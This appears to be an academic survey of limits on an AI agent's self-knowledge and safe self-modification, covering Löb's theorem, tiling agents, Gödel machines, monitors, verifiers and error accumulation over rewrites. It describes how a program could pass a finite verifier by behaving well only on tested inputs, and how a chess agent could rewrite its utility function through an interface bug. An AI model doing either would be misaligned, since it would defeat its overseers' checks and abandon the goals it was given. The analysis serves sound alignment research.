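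Lloyd then adds a deadline, after which silence counts as "no". An observer can now learn any decision by waiting for the deadline, but a general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. The proof uses a table with a numbered row for each decision-maker and a numbered column for each problem. Suppose a method could fill in any entry before the deadline. Then someone could build a decision-maker *g* that, when given problem *k*, uses the method to find the entry in row *k* and column *k* and gives the opposite answer. Since *g* also meets the deadline, it has its own row. But its answer to the problem with the same number as that row would have to be the opposite of itself, so no such method exists.

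Lloyd's summary, "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself," does not hold for every decision. Suppose an agent adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, then turns left if the total is even. A formula gives the total, 500,000,500,000, in a few steps, so the agent could predict its turn long before it finished adding.

But an agent that found this shortcut would probably start using it to decide, and then it could no longer predict a decision faster than it made one. As an agent becomes more efficient, it may therefore find it harder to predict its decisions before making them. This is mostly harmless, because the agent knows each decision at least as early as it would have predicted it without the shortcut.

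### Devices that cannot infer themselves

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves limits that don't depend on computing power. His "inference devices" are an abstract description of anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device is a pair of functions on *U*. The setup, *X*(*u*), describes how the device is configured in history *u*, including the question it is to answer. The conclusion, *Y*(*u*), is its yes-or-no answer.

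The device infers a quantity *Γ* if, for every possible value *γ*, it has some setup such that it correctly answers "does *Γ* equal *γ*?" in every history with that setup. For example, a thermometer and the person reading it together infer the temperature if they can correctly answer "is it 20 degrees?" and the same question for every other possible temperature.

No device can infer its own conclusion. If a device is asked "will you answer no?", both "yes" and "no" are false answers. So there is at least one yes-or-no question that it can't reliably answer, even if it has unlimited computing power or its program already contains the correct answer. Another device may be able to answer that question.

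Wolpert also considers two devices that are independent, meaning that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. At most one can infer the other. If both could, someone could set up the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first. Their answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

Suppose an agent has a planner and a monitor that it can configure independently. If the monitor can infer the planner's conclusions, the planner cannot also infer the monitor's. A third module could watch the monitor, but something else would have to watch the third.

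In a later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert calls some of the proofs almost trivial and notes that the results apply even to devices incapable of self-reference. They would also hold in a finite universe without chaos. But they concern guaranteed answers to every question of a certain kind, and the question in the proof is about the device's own answer. The van program can find out why it avoids the bridge without answering that question.

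Wolpert also rejects a broader claim by earlier writers, that a prediction of a person's future cannot take account of the effect of the person learning it. He points out that adaptive control theory does take account of such effects. The van program that follows its own prediction is a simple example.

### Programs too large to understand

Even without a logical obstacle, an agent's program may simply be too large and tangled to understand. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, made this argument about a program for the whole human mind. He estimated how many items such a program would contain:

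| Part of the mind | Items |
|---|---|
| Dictionary of words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General knowledge | 100,000 |
| Memories of events | 2,000,000 |
| Goals | 100,000 |
| Categories for perception and movement | 600,000 |

This comes to about 3 million, and Cherniak works with a range of 1 to 10 million. Ten million items of 100 statements each would make a program of a billion statements. He cites studies that found about one fault per 100 statements even in properly tested software. At that rate, the program would contain about 10 million faults.

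A program for a mind would be hard to check because of its structure as well as its size. Almost any belief may affect any other, and a fault in one place can spread. A computer disk is also large, but its parts are fairly independent, so an engineer can test a sample of them. Cherniak also expects the program to be a "kludge", a patchwork of special-purpose procedures, because a mind with limited time needs shortcuts. These shortcuts sometimes give wrong answers, so nobody can prove them correct. An engineer can only ask whether they are right often enough in the situations that matter, and those situations are hard to specify.

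Formal proof did not look promising either. Cherniak reports that the computer scientist David Parnas had seen such proofs only for programs well under 500 lines long. Researchers have since completed proofs for longer programs, including a machine-checked proof in 2009 for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. But a program with a billion statements would be about 100,000 times longer than seL4.

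Access to its own source code may not help an agent much in understanding itself. Cherniak estimates that the genetic instructions for the brain would fill 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages, far fewer than the program of an adult mind. Similarly, an agent could understand its short learning rule perfectly and still be unable to understand what it had learned.

He does not claim to prove that the mind's program is impossible to understand. He thinks people should be able to understand its overall plan and small modules that separate cleanly from the rest. He also allows that a simpler program might show the full range of human-level intelligence. His argument is about human readers, and an artificial agent might read its own code much faster. But a more complex agent has more code to read and more connections to follow. If every module can affect every other, doubling the number of modules from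 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check, from 499,500 to 1,999,000.

### A claimed proof that alignment is unverifiable

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) applies limits like these to alignment, meaning whether an AI system keeps to the safety constraints that people set. It claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of a sufficiently general AI system infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. It also claims that no algorithm can certify in advance that the system will remain safe after it next modifies itself.

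The theorem about self-modification concerns a computable rule that turns every program into its successor. Its main assumptions are:

- Programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour.
- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change will preserve the program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because preserving this status is a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

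This theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita also claims that even when the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. That does not follow from the theorem, and one of the preprint's own examples contradicts it. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and its successor gives no output for any input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The undecidable question in this example is whether the present version is safe.

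The stronger claim holds for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and its successor gives input 0 the same answer that the old program gave input 1. Knowing that the old program was safe then doesn't help determine whether its successor is safe, and no algorithm can determine this for every program.

The results also depend on a generous definition of a general AI system. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that such a system can run any computation and change itself in any computable way, and treats a system whose behaviour has stopped changing as narrow. The conclusion that only narrow systems can have lasting certificates therefore depends partly on this definition. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in reasonable time.

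Another of its theorems concerns verifiers that test a finite number of inputs. A program can always pass such a verifier's tests by behaving well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. But the theorem doesn't cover verifiers that read code. If a program's only instruction is to answer 0, a reader can tell how it will respond to infinitely many inputs. An agent inspecting its own code can also read the instructions, so the theorem has little bearing on self-transparency.

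The preprint has a single author, lists no journal and shows no sign of peer review. The classical theorems it uses are well established, but its broader claims about general AI need independent checking.

### Which limits tighten as agents grow?

Only limits that tighten as an agent grows more complex support a trade-off. The others set the same ceiling on self-knowledge for every agent.

| Limit | Effect of greater complexity |
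|---|---|
| Wolpert's unanswerable question | None, since every device has one |
| Rice's theorem | None once the agent must judge arbitrary programs |
| Defying one's own prediction | None in itself, since it depends on how the agent uses the prediction |
| Counting states | More bits are missing unless the self-model grows as fast as the rest |
| Exhaustive checking | Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states |
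| Predicting oneself ahead of time | Harder if the agent removes wasted steps |
| Understanding a tangled program | Harder with size, and especially with more connections |

Very simple agents aren't a clear exception to the ceilings. Lloyd discusses a thermostat with only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK". A more capable computer can predict everything the thermostat does, but the thermostat has no room to model itself, so it is transparent to others but not to itself.

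A more capable agent usually has more computing power for examining itself, so self-examination gets harder only if the work required grows faster than that power. For exhaustive checking it clearly does, since doubling the memory squares the number of possible states. This supports the weak reading of the trade-off for agents that need exact answers about everything they might do. For a tangled program, the growth depends on how many of the possible connections between its parts actually exist. An agent could become more capable by adding modules that barely affect one another, or by replacing a complicated procedure with a simpler and better one.

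### Coarse models and checkable programs

An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by relying on coarse facts about itself, which are enough for many purposes. The van program may be unable to predict its exact route without planning it, but it can predict that it will have an answer within two seconds if a timer stops the search and returns the best route so far. Lloyd makes a similar point about a phone's operating system, which can report its memory use but has to run its algorithms to determine what they will decide.

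An agent can also restrict itself to programs that are easier to check. If every loop has a limit on its repetitions set in advance, every program is certain to stop. Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that guaranteed halting could make alignment decidable, according to Gumbau Mezquita. Some computable functions have no program in such a language, but an agent with a firm deadline loses little, because it could not have used a program that ran past the deadline. However, a program that is certain to stop may still give a bad answer, and checking every case may still take too long.

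The same approach works for self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem about successors may not apply if the agent can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this makes the agent less able to improve itself. Another option is to require a proof that each change is safe before the agent makes it. The agent then has to reject safe changes whose proofs are too long, and Löb's theorem causes further problems if the proof is about the agent's own reasoning.

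Often only a small part of the agent needs to be checkable. Suppose the van program passes every route through a ten-line filter that rejects any route over the bridge, and no other part of the program can send commands to the van. Anyone who understands the filter and this arrangement can prove that the van will never cross the bridge, even if the planner has a million lines and rewrites itself every night. The proof doesn't explain why the planner prefers one permitted route to another, or why the filter forbids the bridge.

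## Can an agent verify a more capable version of itself before becoming it?

An agent that rewrites itself has to decide whether to run a successor before seeing it act. If the successor will be more capable, the agent usually can't predict what the successor will do. Anyone who could predict a chess master's every move could play as well as the master by making the same moves.

*Embedded Agency* therefore sets a weaker requirement. The agent should be able to trust its successor to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without predicting exactly what the successor will do. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked that it is difficult to write characters more intelligent than their author. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers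 could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win.

A self-modifying agent can reason about its successor in the same way. With the bridge filter in place, for example, the van program can prove that a new planner will never send the van over the bridge, even if it can't predict any of that planner's routes.

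For a given amount of computing, the more the successor outperforms the agent at a task, the fewer of the successor's decisions in that task the agent can predict. But if the successor is more capable only because it runs the same program twice as fast, the agent can predict all its decisions given twice as long. The agent loses only the ability to predict particular actions, and may still know every line of the successor's code.

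### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software has two parts, a problem solver that acts in the world and a proof searcher. The searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the agent's utility function and the agent's own initial code. It then works as follows:

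1. It runs many short programs that generate proofs and candidate rewrites.
2. When one of these programs requests a check, it tests whether the last theorem has the form "switching to this rewrite at time *t* gives higher expected utility than not switching".
3. If so, and if time *t* has not yet passed, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.

An agent that doesn't switch keeps searching, so the expected utility of not switching already includes every better rewrite it might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent.

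A Gödel machine has a complete description of its initial code, and every rewrite comes with a proof of its benefit. It can also read its own state, except for parts that reading would change, such as the pointer to the instruction it is running. Sometimes it can work out even these by analysing the code.

The proof requirement forces the agent to pass up some improvements. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements that a particular rewrite is useful. A resource-bounded agent must also pass up any rewrite that it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has.

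The second restriction is probably more serious in practice. In Schmidhuber's initial search method, each proof-generating program gets a share of the running time equal to its probability. If there are 10 possible instructions, all equally likely, a program of 20 instructions gets 10⁻²⁰ of the running time. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, that is about one step every 3,000 years. Designers can give promising programs a higher probability. The agent can also replace the search method once it proves that another is better, but it has to find that proof with its current method.

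Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. But programmers regularly adopt changes they have tested but not proved useful. A stronger defence of the design is that many proofs can be easy, because the agent only has to show which option is better, not calculate the value of each. For example, it may be simple to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the new version.

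### Löb's theorem

Before a Gödel machine can become another Gödel machine, it has to reason about proofs that its successor will find. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes this difficult.

Let *T* be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □*φ* be the statement "*T* proves *φ*". People who rely on *T* normally assume that whatever it proves is true, which is written □*φ* → *φ*. By Löb's theorem, as stated in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026), if *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* proves *φ*. So *T* can prove □*φ* → *φ* only for statements *φ* that it can already prove.

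The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself, by much the same trick that lets a program obtain its own text. *L* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*". Suppose *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. Then *T* also proves each of these lines:

1. *L* → (□*L* → *φ*), by the definition of *L*.
2. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*φ*), because *T* can prove that it proves line 1 and that it can combine proofs.
3. □*L* → □*φ*, because whenever *T* proves *L*, it also proves that it does.
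4. □*L* → *φ*, from line 3 and □*φ* → *φ*.
5. *L*, because line 4 is what *L* says.
6. □*L*, because *T* has just proved *L*.
7. *φ*, from lines 4 and 6.

If *φ* is "0 = 1", then □*φ* → *φ* amounts to "*T* is consistent". A theory that proved this about itself would also prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

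An agent can't avoid the problem by looking only at short proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *φ*[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*. If the theory proves that, for all *k* above some number, *φ*[*k*] is true whenever it has a proof of length at most *k*, then *φ*[*k*] has such a proof for all large enough *k*.

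This can be useful, for example in a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other player will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough, even though each one's cooperation appears to depend on the other's. A proof within the limit that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

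### Trust that runs out

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed how the theorem affects self-modification. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors similar to itself, which approve similar successors in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe the obstacle using a simple model. The agent has a default action for every observation. An untrusted component, the suggester, may propose another action together with a proof in *T* that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the action only if the proof is valid.

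Now the suggester proposes becoming a successor with the same design, which will check proofs in a theory *T*′. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will always do one of two things:

- take its default action, or
- take an action that *T*′ proves to be at least as good as the default.

To approve the change, the agent has to infer "the action is at least as good" from "*T*′ proves that the action is at least as good". If *T*′ is the same theory as *T*, the agent can't safely make this inference. Adding the inference to *T* as an axiom would, by Löb's theorem, let *T* prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and even that 0 = 1. Without the axiom, the agent can't approve the successor by this argument, even if the change is obviously harmless. The agent faces the same difficulty if it keeps its code unchanged, because tomorrow's agent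 will also act on proofs in *T*.

An agent can use a stronger theory to justify trusting a weaker one. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches *T*₀ and can't use this argument to approve another successor.

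Each step also makes the agent a weaker reasoner. Consider Goodstein sequences, which are sequences of whole numbers that usually grow enormously before falling to zero. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, can prove that the sequence reaches zero for any particular starting number, but not for all of them at once. Adding axioms stating that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true gives a stronger theory that can prove the general claim. An agent that moved from this stronger theory to Peano arithmetic would lose that theorem.

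Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfying, but it may be adequate for an agent with a finite life. An agent that will rewrite itself at most a trillion times could start with *T*ₙ where *n* is a trillion, a number that fits in 40 bits, but it would have to know that limit in advance. The theories are all consistent if one accepts an assumption about large infinite sets that mathematicians often use to prove ZFC consistent.

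Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't verify a successor that uses the same theory. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than doing nothing, because doing nothing means continuing as a Gödel machine. If the theory were inconsistent, that machine might accept any policy, and could happen to accept the best one. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the theory is consistent, which the machine can't prove.

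Some rewrites don't depend on a later prover, though. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that earns the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. If every delay loses reward that the agent can't make up, starting now is better than starting later, whatever a future prover might accept.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent that trusts successors using its own theory can postpone its goal forever. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

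An agent that uses only ZFC can't use this argument to justify waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites therefore also prevents this mistake. A good solution must allow the rewrites without bringing back the paradox.

The most promising partial solution in Fallenstein and Soares's paper does this for some kinds of claims. It uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. An agent using theory *T*ₙ can trust the next one, *T*ₙ₊₁, about claims of the form "for every time *t*, a certain checkable condition holds up to *t*", such as "the van never crosses the bridge". Because each rewrite moves the agent up the sequence, which has no end, it can justify any number of rewrites.

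The button problem does not recur because this solution covers only claims that a finite observation could refute, and no finite observation could refute "someone will eventually press the button". An agent that relies on this solution can therefore trust its successors never to cause a given harm, but not to finish a task at some unspecified time.

Discounting lets the agent include ordinary goals. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Everything after the tenth step then adds at most 1/1,024 to the total. One plan is at least as good as another exactly when, after any finite number of steps, the first plan's utility so far plus the most it could still gain is at least the second plan's utility so far. This condition has the required form. The agent also cares when it presses the button, since waiting reduces the value.

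These results concern narrow kinds of agent. *Embedded Agency* notes that work on Vingean reflection has covered only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which look for any option that meets a threshold.

### Trust based on probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities doesn't need to be certain that its successor is right, but this doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to try to get around the Löbian obstacle, was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

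In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Each day, a logical inductor assigns every statement a probability, which serves as the price of a bet on that statement. The prices must prevent any trader with a polynomial-time strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

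Such an inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. If *P*ₙ is its probability on day *n* and *m* is a later day, then roughly

*P*ₙ(*φ* | *P*ₘ(*φ*) ≥ *p*) ≳ *p*

The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows". If the inductor learns only that next year it will consider a rewrite 90% likely to be safe, it should consider that about 90% likely, or more, today. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that its later beliefs are correct. It can also become almost certain that its theory has no contradiction provable in, say, 10ⁿ symbols, even though it can't prove the theory consistent.

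This restores an agent's trust in its own future thinking but leaves most of the problem of self-modification unsolved. The guarantee holds only in the limit, with no general bound on how long the inductor takes to become reliable, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. It also covers only an inductor that keeps running the same algorithm, while a self-modifying agent has to judge a different algorithm and decide what to do. *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes research on when one logical inductor should trust another.

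In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove that agents that reason this way tile. Under their assumptions, one version of the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best action that leaves it unchanged.

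That result shows that the agent is stable, but not that it can verify a more capable successor. The proof assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent has no use for a successor that reasons better, so the assumption removes the main reason for Vingean reflection.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated working note, tries to remove the assumption. It finds that an error *ε* in the agent's estimate of its future choices raises the apparent advantage of self-modification by at most *ε*. For an agent that learns well enough, the average error over time goes to zero. The proofs need independent checking, and the main version still assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another.

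In an example from the note, action A is better than B whatever the agent does in a second situation. If the agent chooses well there, A is worth 0.9 and B 0.8, and if it chooses badly, A is worth 0.2 and B 0.1. But suppose the agent believes it would take A only if it chose badly in the second situation, and B only if it chose well there. Then A looks worth 0.2 and B 0.8, so the agent picks B, the worse action.

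*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a proof-based agent that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe, and modifies the agent so that it can trust itself again.

### Does something have to stay outside the change?

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, approaches self-modification through algebra instead of proofs. He considers an agent that can rewrite even the tests by which it tells its own features apart. Three operators act on the agent's possible states. The update *U* changes the agent, the discrimination *D* applies its tests, and the self-representation *R* produces its self-model. All three are linear maps, so they can be thought of as matrices. The commutator

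[*U*, *D*] = *UD* − *DU*

is zero if the order of the two operations makes no difference. Perrier calls anything that commutes with *U* a "supplement", a term he takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. It is the stable structure that lets us say what the update is changing.

His main theorem concerns a self-model built from the tests by adding and multiplying *D* with operators that commute with *U*. In that case

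[*U*, *R*] = Σ *A*ⱼ[*U*, *D*]*B*ⱼ

for some operators *A*ⱼ and *B*ⱼ. This follows from the product rule [*U*, *XY*] = [*U*, *X*]*Y* + *X*[*U*, *Y*]. For example, if *R* = *D*², then [*U*, *R*] = [*U*, *D*]*D* + *D*[*U*, *D*]. So if the update doesn't commute with the tests, it usually doesn't commute with the self-model either, and describing the agent before the update gives a different result from describing it afterwards. The exceptions are cases where the terms cancel or vanish.

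Perrier treats these exceptions as special cases, but an agent could design its self-model to use them. Suppose a van program can be in four states, and an update swaps its two methods of choosing routes:

| State | Test result before | Test result after |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, route chosen by rule | 1 | −1 |
| Driving, route chosen by search | −1 | 1 |
| Parked, route chosen by rule | 2 | −2 |
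| Parked, route chosen by search | −2 | 2 |

The update and the test do not commute, but the square of the test result is 1 for driving and 4 for parked, both before and after the update. A self-model that uses only the square is therefore stable and still contains useful information.

Perrier says that an agent has unconditional identity if all three operators preserve some nontrivial division of its states, and concludes that strong self-modification leaves no such division. In this example, all three preserve the division between driving and parked, even if *R* is the full test *D*. His theorems restrict which divisions can survive but do not rule them all out.

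A nonzero commutator also doesn't show that the new self-model is false, because the theorem compares two ways of combining an update with a description and doesn't compare either description with the agent itself. A successor could describe itself accurately in terms its predecessor never used.

Perrier is more convincing when he makes the more modest claim that the part of a system that carries out a change must stay unmodified at least during the change. He cites work by Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, who found that anyone building a real Gödel machine must either add evaluators endlessly or declare one part fixed. But the fixed part need not be the same each time. An agent could keep its checker fixed while it rewrites its planner, then do the reverse.

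Gumbau Mezquita shows why adding more checkers may not help by imagining a tower of supervisors, each checking the one below. If every supervisor can rewrite itself arbitrarily, the theorem about successors also applies to the supervisors under the same assumptions, so adding another one only moves the problem up a level. A supervisor that can't rewrite itself avoids this problem but doesn't improve. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a forum post about tiling research, would similarly prefer research that assumes a fixed upper level in the learning algorithm, provided the system below it can still become very powerful.

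We can conclude little from Perrier's model about whether a resource-bounded agent faces a trade-off between capability and self-transparency, because the model has no limits on memory, time or bandwidth and its theorem holds equally for weak and powerful agents. The theorem is linked to capability only by a separate claim that a maximally adaptive agent must be able to change every part of itself, including its tests. Löb's theorem does not establish a trade-off either, since it applies to every consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic, however much computing power the agent has. Of the limits considered here, only the difficulty of predicting a successor's actions clearly grows with the successor's capability.

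### Tests instead of proofs

Most engineers would test a new planner rather than prove a theorem about it. The van program could run the old and new planners on last year's trips and compare the travel times. Measuring how long a route takes is much easier than finding the fastest one, so the program can recognize a better planner even if it couldn't have found the same routes itself.

The Löbian obstacle affects agents that require a proof. An agent willing to accept a small risk can rely on evidence instead, which is a strong objection to treating the obstacle as a limit on agents in general. If a successor passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the agent can be 95% confident that the successor's failure rate on similar cases is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 successful tests, that is about one in 1,000.

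However, the agent would need about 3 million successful trips to show that a disaster happens on fewer than one trip in a million. The figures also hold only if future trips resemble the tests. A rewrite that changes the planner's goals might not change the van's behavior until the van reaches a city where the old and new goals conflict.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they argue that it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They think a self-improving agent would probably use it whenever it wanted very high confidence in some property of its successor. An agent can combine proof with testing, for example by proving that every route passes through the bridge filter and testing whether the planner finds good routes. It then accepts some chance of error, with each rewrite, in everything that it only tests.

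## Do small errors build up over many rewrites?

If each rewrite has a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, an agent that makes 1,000 independent rewrites has about a 63% chance of introducing at least one. Faults too small for any test to catch may also add up to drift, a gradual change in the agent's behaviour or goals. Whether this happens depends on the kind of error, because some errors do no more damage after a million rewrites than after one, while others can leave the agent useless.

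### Rewriting without error

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if it could change itself in any way at any time. Along with each action, their agent chooses either its next policy or its next utility function. The outcome depends on how the agent values the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
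|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one | It adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | It is indifferent to rewrites, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | It makes only harmless rewrites |

One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program would do this, because it would then rate every future as perfect. A realistic program would not, because it currently values winning at chess, and its successor would have no reason to win.

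For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first version chooses optimally, every later version also chooses optimally by the first version's standards. At each step the agent could keep its present policy. It gives every observation some probability, so a successor that would respond badly to even one of them has a lower expected utility than the present policy. The agent therefore never chooses such a successor, and the same reasoning applies to the next version. The proof assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on the rewrites, and it covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its own choices.

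Such an agent has little to gain from rewriting itself, apart from faster computation. A resource-bounded agent has more to gain, but it can't always choose optimally.

### How a 1% loss can become total

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* studies *ε*-optimizers, which are agents whose choices are worth at most *ε* less than the best one available. The agent discounts the future, so a reward at step *t* counts for *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ as much as the same reward at step 1, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. If it can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, its total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − *γ*), or 10 when *γ* = 0.9. Dividing values by this maximum puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

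On that scale, everything after step *n* is worth *γ*ⁿ at the start. Since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097, an agent with *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01 may accept a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and is worthless from then on. The loss is less than 1% when valued at the start, but by step 45 it is everything the agent could still have gained.

The paper's theorem gives the general limit. On the same scale, the agent's expected loss, measured at step *t*, is at most

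min(*ε*/*γ*ᵗ⁻¹, 1)

This follows because a loss of *δ* at step *t* was worth *γ*ᵗ⁻¹*δ* at step 1, and the agent's first choice could not have been more than *ε* below the best. For *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01, the limits on *δ* are as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss of remaining value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 7.4% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 40 | 61% |
| 45 | 100% |

The paper uses the undivided scale, on which the same error is 0.1. If the error on that scale were 0.01, ten times smaller, total collapse would be possible only after step 66.

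An agent can come close to this limit. The paper describes a chain of policies in which each hands over to the next. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies take the right action and all later ones take the wrong action. The first policy is still an *ε*-optimizer because the failures come so late that they hardly count.

A more patient agent can stay safe for longer. With the same error of 1%, total collapse becomes possible after 7 steps if *γ* = 0.5, and after 459 steps if *γ* = 0.99. Greater accuracy helps little. If *γ* = 0.9, making the error a hundred times smaller only postpones the possible collapse from step 44 to step 88.

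Whether the collapse matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its owner cares very little about what happens after step 44, the agent has lost almost nothing of value. But if its designers use discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, the agent can throw away most of what they want.

The loss grows exponentially, but the proof does not require errors to build on one another. It limits the agent's error only at the start, so a single rewrite could install a program that fails at step 45. A program that couldn't rewrite itself might have the same flaw from the beginning, but the paper's comparison with unmodified agents rules this out by assuming that their choices stay within *ε* of the best in every situation. If every successor also met that standard, the loss would never exceed *ε*. Self-modification is dangerous here because a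 rewrite can remove the decision procedure that kept the error small.

The limit also applies only to the average over possible observations. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first observation is a warning signal. The agent may accept a successor that would be worthless from the second step on if the signal appeared, because the expected loss is only 0.9%. If the signal appears, the loss is total long before step 45.

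### Errors that do not grow

The paper also considers agents that choose perfectly but have mistaken knowledge. Their worst-case losses are the same at every step, whether or not they can rewrite themselves. With a discount factor of 0.9, except where stated, the limits are:

| Mistake | Limit on the loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 2% |
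| Probabilities of observations wrong by up to one percentage point | About 17% |
| Discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99 | About 87% |

A perfect optimizer chooses successors that are also optimal according to its own beliefs and goals, so these losses don't grow. If a van-routing program wrongly believes that the bridge is slow, each successor will send the van on the same detour, but the detour won't get longer. This guarantee fails if the agent also makes errors in choosing, because the exponential term then returns.

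A loss can be large even if it doesn't grow with each rewrite. Suppose an agent must choose between seven steps of reward followed by nothing, and seven steps of nothing followed by reward forever. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 0.07 and the second 0.93. If the agent mistakenly uses 0.9, the values become 0.52 and 0.48, so it chooses the first.

### Can the agent still learn?

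An agent that performs well today may rewrite itself into one that can't learn reliably from new data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when this happens. An earlier version was titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*.

A model class is the set of prediction rules an agent can represent. Its capacity can be measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the van program uses a trip's departure time to predict whether it will be late, with rules of the form "late if it leaves after time *k*". This class has a VC dimension of 1 because it can label any single trip late or on time, but it can't label an earlier trip late and a later one on time. If the rules could label any set of departure times late, the VC dimension would be infinite.

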